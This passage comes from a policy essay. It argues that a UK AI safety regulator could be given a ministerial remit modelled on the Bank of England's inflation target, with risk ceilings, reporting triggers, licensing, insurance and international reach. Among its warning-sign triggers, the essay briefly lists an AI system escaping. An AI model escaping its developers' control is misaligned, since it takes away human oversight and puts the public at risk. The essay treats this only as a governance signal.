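The economy usually grows or shrinks by a few per cent between the Chancellor's yearly letters to the Bank, but AI changes much faster. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow about tenfold between yearly letters. A horizon of 27 hours when the minister signs one letter could be about 270 hours,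 or nearly seven working weeks, by the next.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, questions whether METR's measure is a guide to real work. He compared projections based on it with data from inside AI companies. For tasks that systems complete 80% of the time, the projected task length was 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. At METR's rate of growth, a factor of 33 amounts to a delay of about 18 months. OpenAI's figure had also been growing much more slowly than the projections, Naam found, so the delay may be getting longer.

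Even on Naam's figures, a capability limit could go out of date within a year. The ceiling should last longer, because 1,000 deaths will be as bad next year as they are now. Because the minister sets the goals and the regulator chooses the means, the regulator can rewrite its capability limits in a week, and the minister has to revisit only how much risk the benefits justify, which changes more slowly.

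That judgement can change if AI systems become much more useful or dangerous. Under the draft, the review therefore comes early if the length of tasks AI systems can complete grows fourfold, which takes about seven months on METR's trend. A minister who found Naam more convincing could use a measure of real work instead, and the review would come later. Ziosi and colleagues list the timing of such revisions as an open problem, because an organisation has to set objectives before it knows much about the system and then keeps learning about it.

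Like New Zealand's first agreement, the draft lets outside shocks reopen the target, but not the conduct of the people the target is meant to restrain. A rival developer's release counts as such conduct, as a pay claim did in New Zealand. If a release could raise the limit, each developer could cite the others' releases, and the limit would rise because they had all expected it to.

### When the regulator has to write

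The Governor must write an open letter if inflation reaches 3.1%. The equivalent trigger for AI would be an incident that killed 1,000 people, but by then an explanation would be of little use. The triggers in the draft are therefore warning signs: the panel's estimate exceeds the ceiling, a system escapes, or a developer refuses to cooperate. People can observe each of these events, even though they can't observe the risk itself.

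The minister should choose triggers that produce a few letters a year. Few people would read weekly letters, but if years passed without one, the first would look like an admission of failure, as it did for the Bank of England in 2007, and the regulator would have a reason to avoid sending it.

The regulator would also depend on developers to report what had gone wrong. Experts in the Schuett survey generally agreed that a company should disclose publicly when it exceeds a threshold. But private-sector experts were less supportive of notifying an independent public body when a model passes a capability limit, with an average score of 0.5 compared with 1.33 for the other experts. The Act would therefore have to make reporting compulsory and protect employees who report what their company has left out.

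### If companies hold most of the levers

The Bank of England sets Bank Rate itself, but an AI regulator has no comparable instrument, because developers design the systems, run the computers and know most about what can go wrong. A target for the regulator might therefore do little to change what developers do.

An AI safety regulator would have to work through private firms, which is a reason to give it strong licensing powers more than an argument against setting it a target. The Financial Policy Committee also works through private firms, since banks hold the capital it requires, and nuclear regulators oversee reactors that others operate. An AI safety regulator would need to be able to see what firms are doing and to stop them.

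The regulator can also act on firms other than developers. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, proposes licences that would require companies supplying large amounts of computing power to track their hardware and check their customers' identities. A developer that refused an inspection could then lose access to the computers it needs. ControlAI also wants the regulator to enforce bans on certain dangerous capabilities in models too small to need a licence. A ban is a tolerance of zero, so under the remit model a minister or Parliament would have to approve it.

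Getting information is the harder problem. Licensed private verifiers, like those in Hadfield and Clark's plan, might not solve it. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that the verifiers would depend on the companies they judge. It proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own money on the assessment. The draft lets the regulator choose the testers, but Parliament could also forbid developers from choosing or directly paying their own testers. A regulator with a legal right to confidential evidence could also read what Anthropic removed from METR's report, though the public would still have to trust the regulator's conclusions.

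### Would a minister set a lax ceiling?

Industry would lobby whoever set the ceiling. A minister might accept a high one to attract investment, believing that any disaster would probably happen under a successor.

This temptation is stronger than the one a Chancellor faces. Financial markets can react badly to a lax inflation target within hours, but if a minister raised the AI ceiling from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, there might be no visible effect for decades.

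Compulsory insurance could provide part of the missing signal, because premiums would rise if insurers thought a looser ceiling had made an accident more likely. If an incident would cost insurers £10 billion, an increase in its annual probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 would raise the expected cost from £1 million to £10 million a year. But an insurer can't pay out more than it owns, so premiums would not reflect the full cost of the largest disasters.

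The draft makes it easier to lower the ceiling than to raise it, which gives Parliament and the regulator time to object to an increase. But a minister who knows that a strict ceiling will be hard to relax may start with a loose one.

Few experts seem to want a minister to set thresholds alone. Experts in the Schuett survey leaned against thresholds set only by governments, with an average score of −0.42, and were much more strongly against those set only by AI companies, at −1.43. In an earlier survey cited by *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), between 51% and 78% of experts wanted third parties to set the thresholds. Experts have no special authority on who should make a political choice, but their doubts about both ministers and companies are reasonable.

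There are at least two other candidates. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, published a plan for a self-regulatory body whose board would write and enforce the rules. Members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. This would protect the board from a change of government, but unelected people would choose the goal. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes that a citizens' assembly decide the pace of development. The assembly would be independent of AI companies and national governments, and would represent humanity's diversity.

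An assembly has a good claim to speak for people who would bear the risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces this concern to the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, who thought that analysts had to consider how society values a risk. But voters cannot remove assembly members who choose badly, so an assembly would fit the remit model best as an adviser. It would recommend a ceiling, and the minister would have to adopt it or explain publicly why not.

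The draft's protections might still fail, and Britain could end up with a ceiling of 1 in 100. But the opposition could then attack that number and promise a lower one, which is hard to do while each company leaves its tolerance unstated.

### One country's letter

Britain can have 2% inflation while a neighbour has 20%, because the exchange rate adjusts. AI risk, however, crosses borders. Suppose ten developers around the world pose equal risk and Britain can license only two of them. If a strict remit letter led those two to cut their risk by 90%, the world's total would fall by 18%.

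Britain could widen its reach by requiring a licence for any system sold in the country. Foreign developers would then have to stay under the ceiling or leave the British market, and some might well leave. The licence would not stop criminals from running a system abroad.

A strict letter could also drive developers abroad, and if two moved to a country without limits, the risk to Britain might rise. The minister could let the regulator take this into account, but then any developer could seek easier terms by threatening to leave. The draft does not let the regulator do this. Koessler and colleagues note that a risk limit has to specify the territory and period it covers, and the minister should settle both before a company threatens to leave.

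Publishing a ceiling on acceptable risk could modestly help governments reach an international agreement, though it would not bind other countries or replace an agreement. If several governments each published one, they could see whether they disagreed about how much risk was acceptable or only about how dangerous the systems were, and focus negotiations on that disagreement.

### Which clauses carry over?

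| Clause | Compared with the monetary model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory objective | Carries over | Parliament can rank safety above AI's benefits, as it ranks prices above growth |
| Secondary objective | Carries over | It discourages the regulator from refusing everything |
| Instruments | Carries over if the Act grants licensing powers | The regulator has to act through companies |
| Target | Needs changing | A ceiling and a lower line replace a symmetrical point |
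| Trade-off | Needs changing | The minister has to state it, because results will not reveal it |
| Reopening the target | Needs changing | It has to exclude competition between developers |
| Reporting trigger | Needs changing | Warnings replace missed targets |
| Renewal | Needs changing | Technical progress can bring the review forward |
| Measure | Fails | No statistic shows whether the regulator has met the target |

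The lack of a measure comparable to inflation is the most serious problem, because the monetary model depends on such a measure to hold the committee accountable. A Chancellor can leave interest rates entirely to the committee because inflation figures will eventually reveal a bad decision. An AI minister would have only estimates and test results, and would need outside experts to check them.

The monetary model's tolerance for temporary misses also does not suit AI safety. After an energy shock, the Monetary Policy Committee can let inflation reach 3.5% and bring it back to 2% over the next few years, but an AI regulator cannot reverse an incident that has killed 1,000 people.
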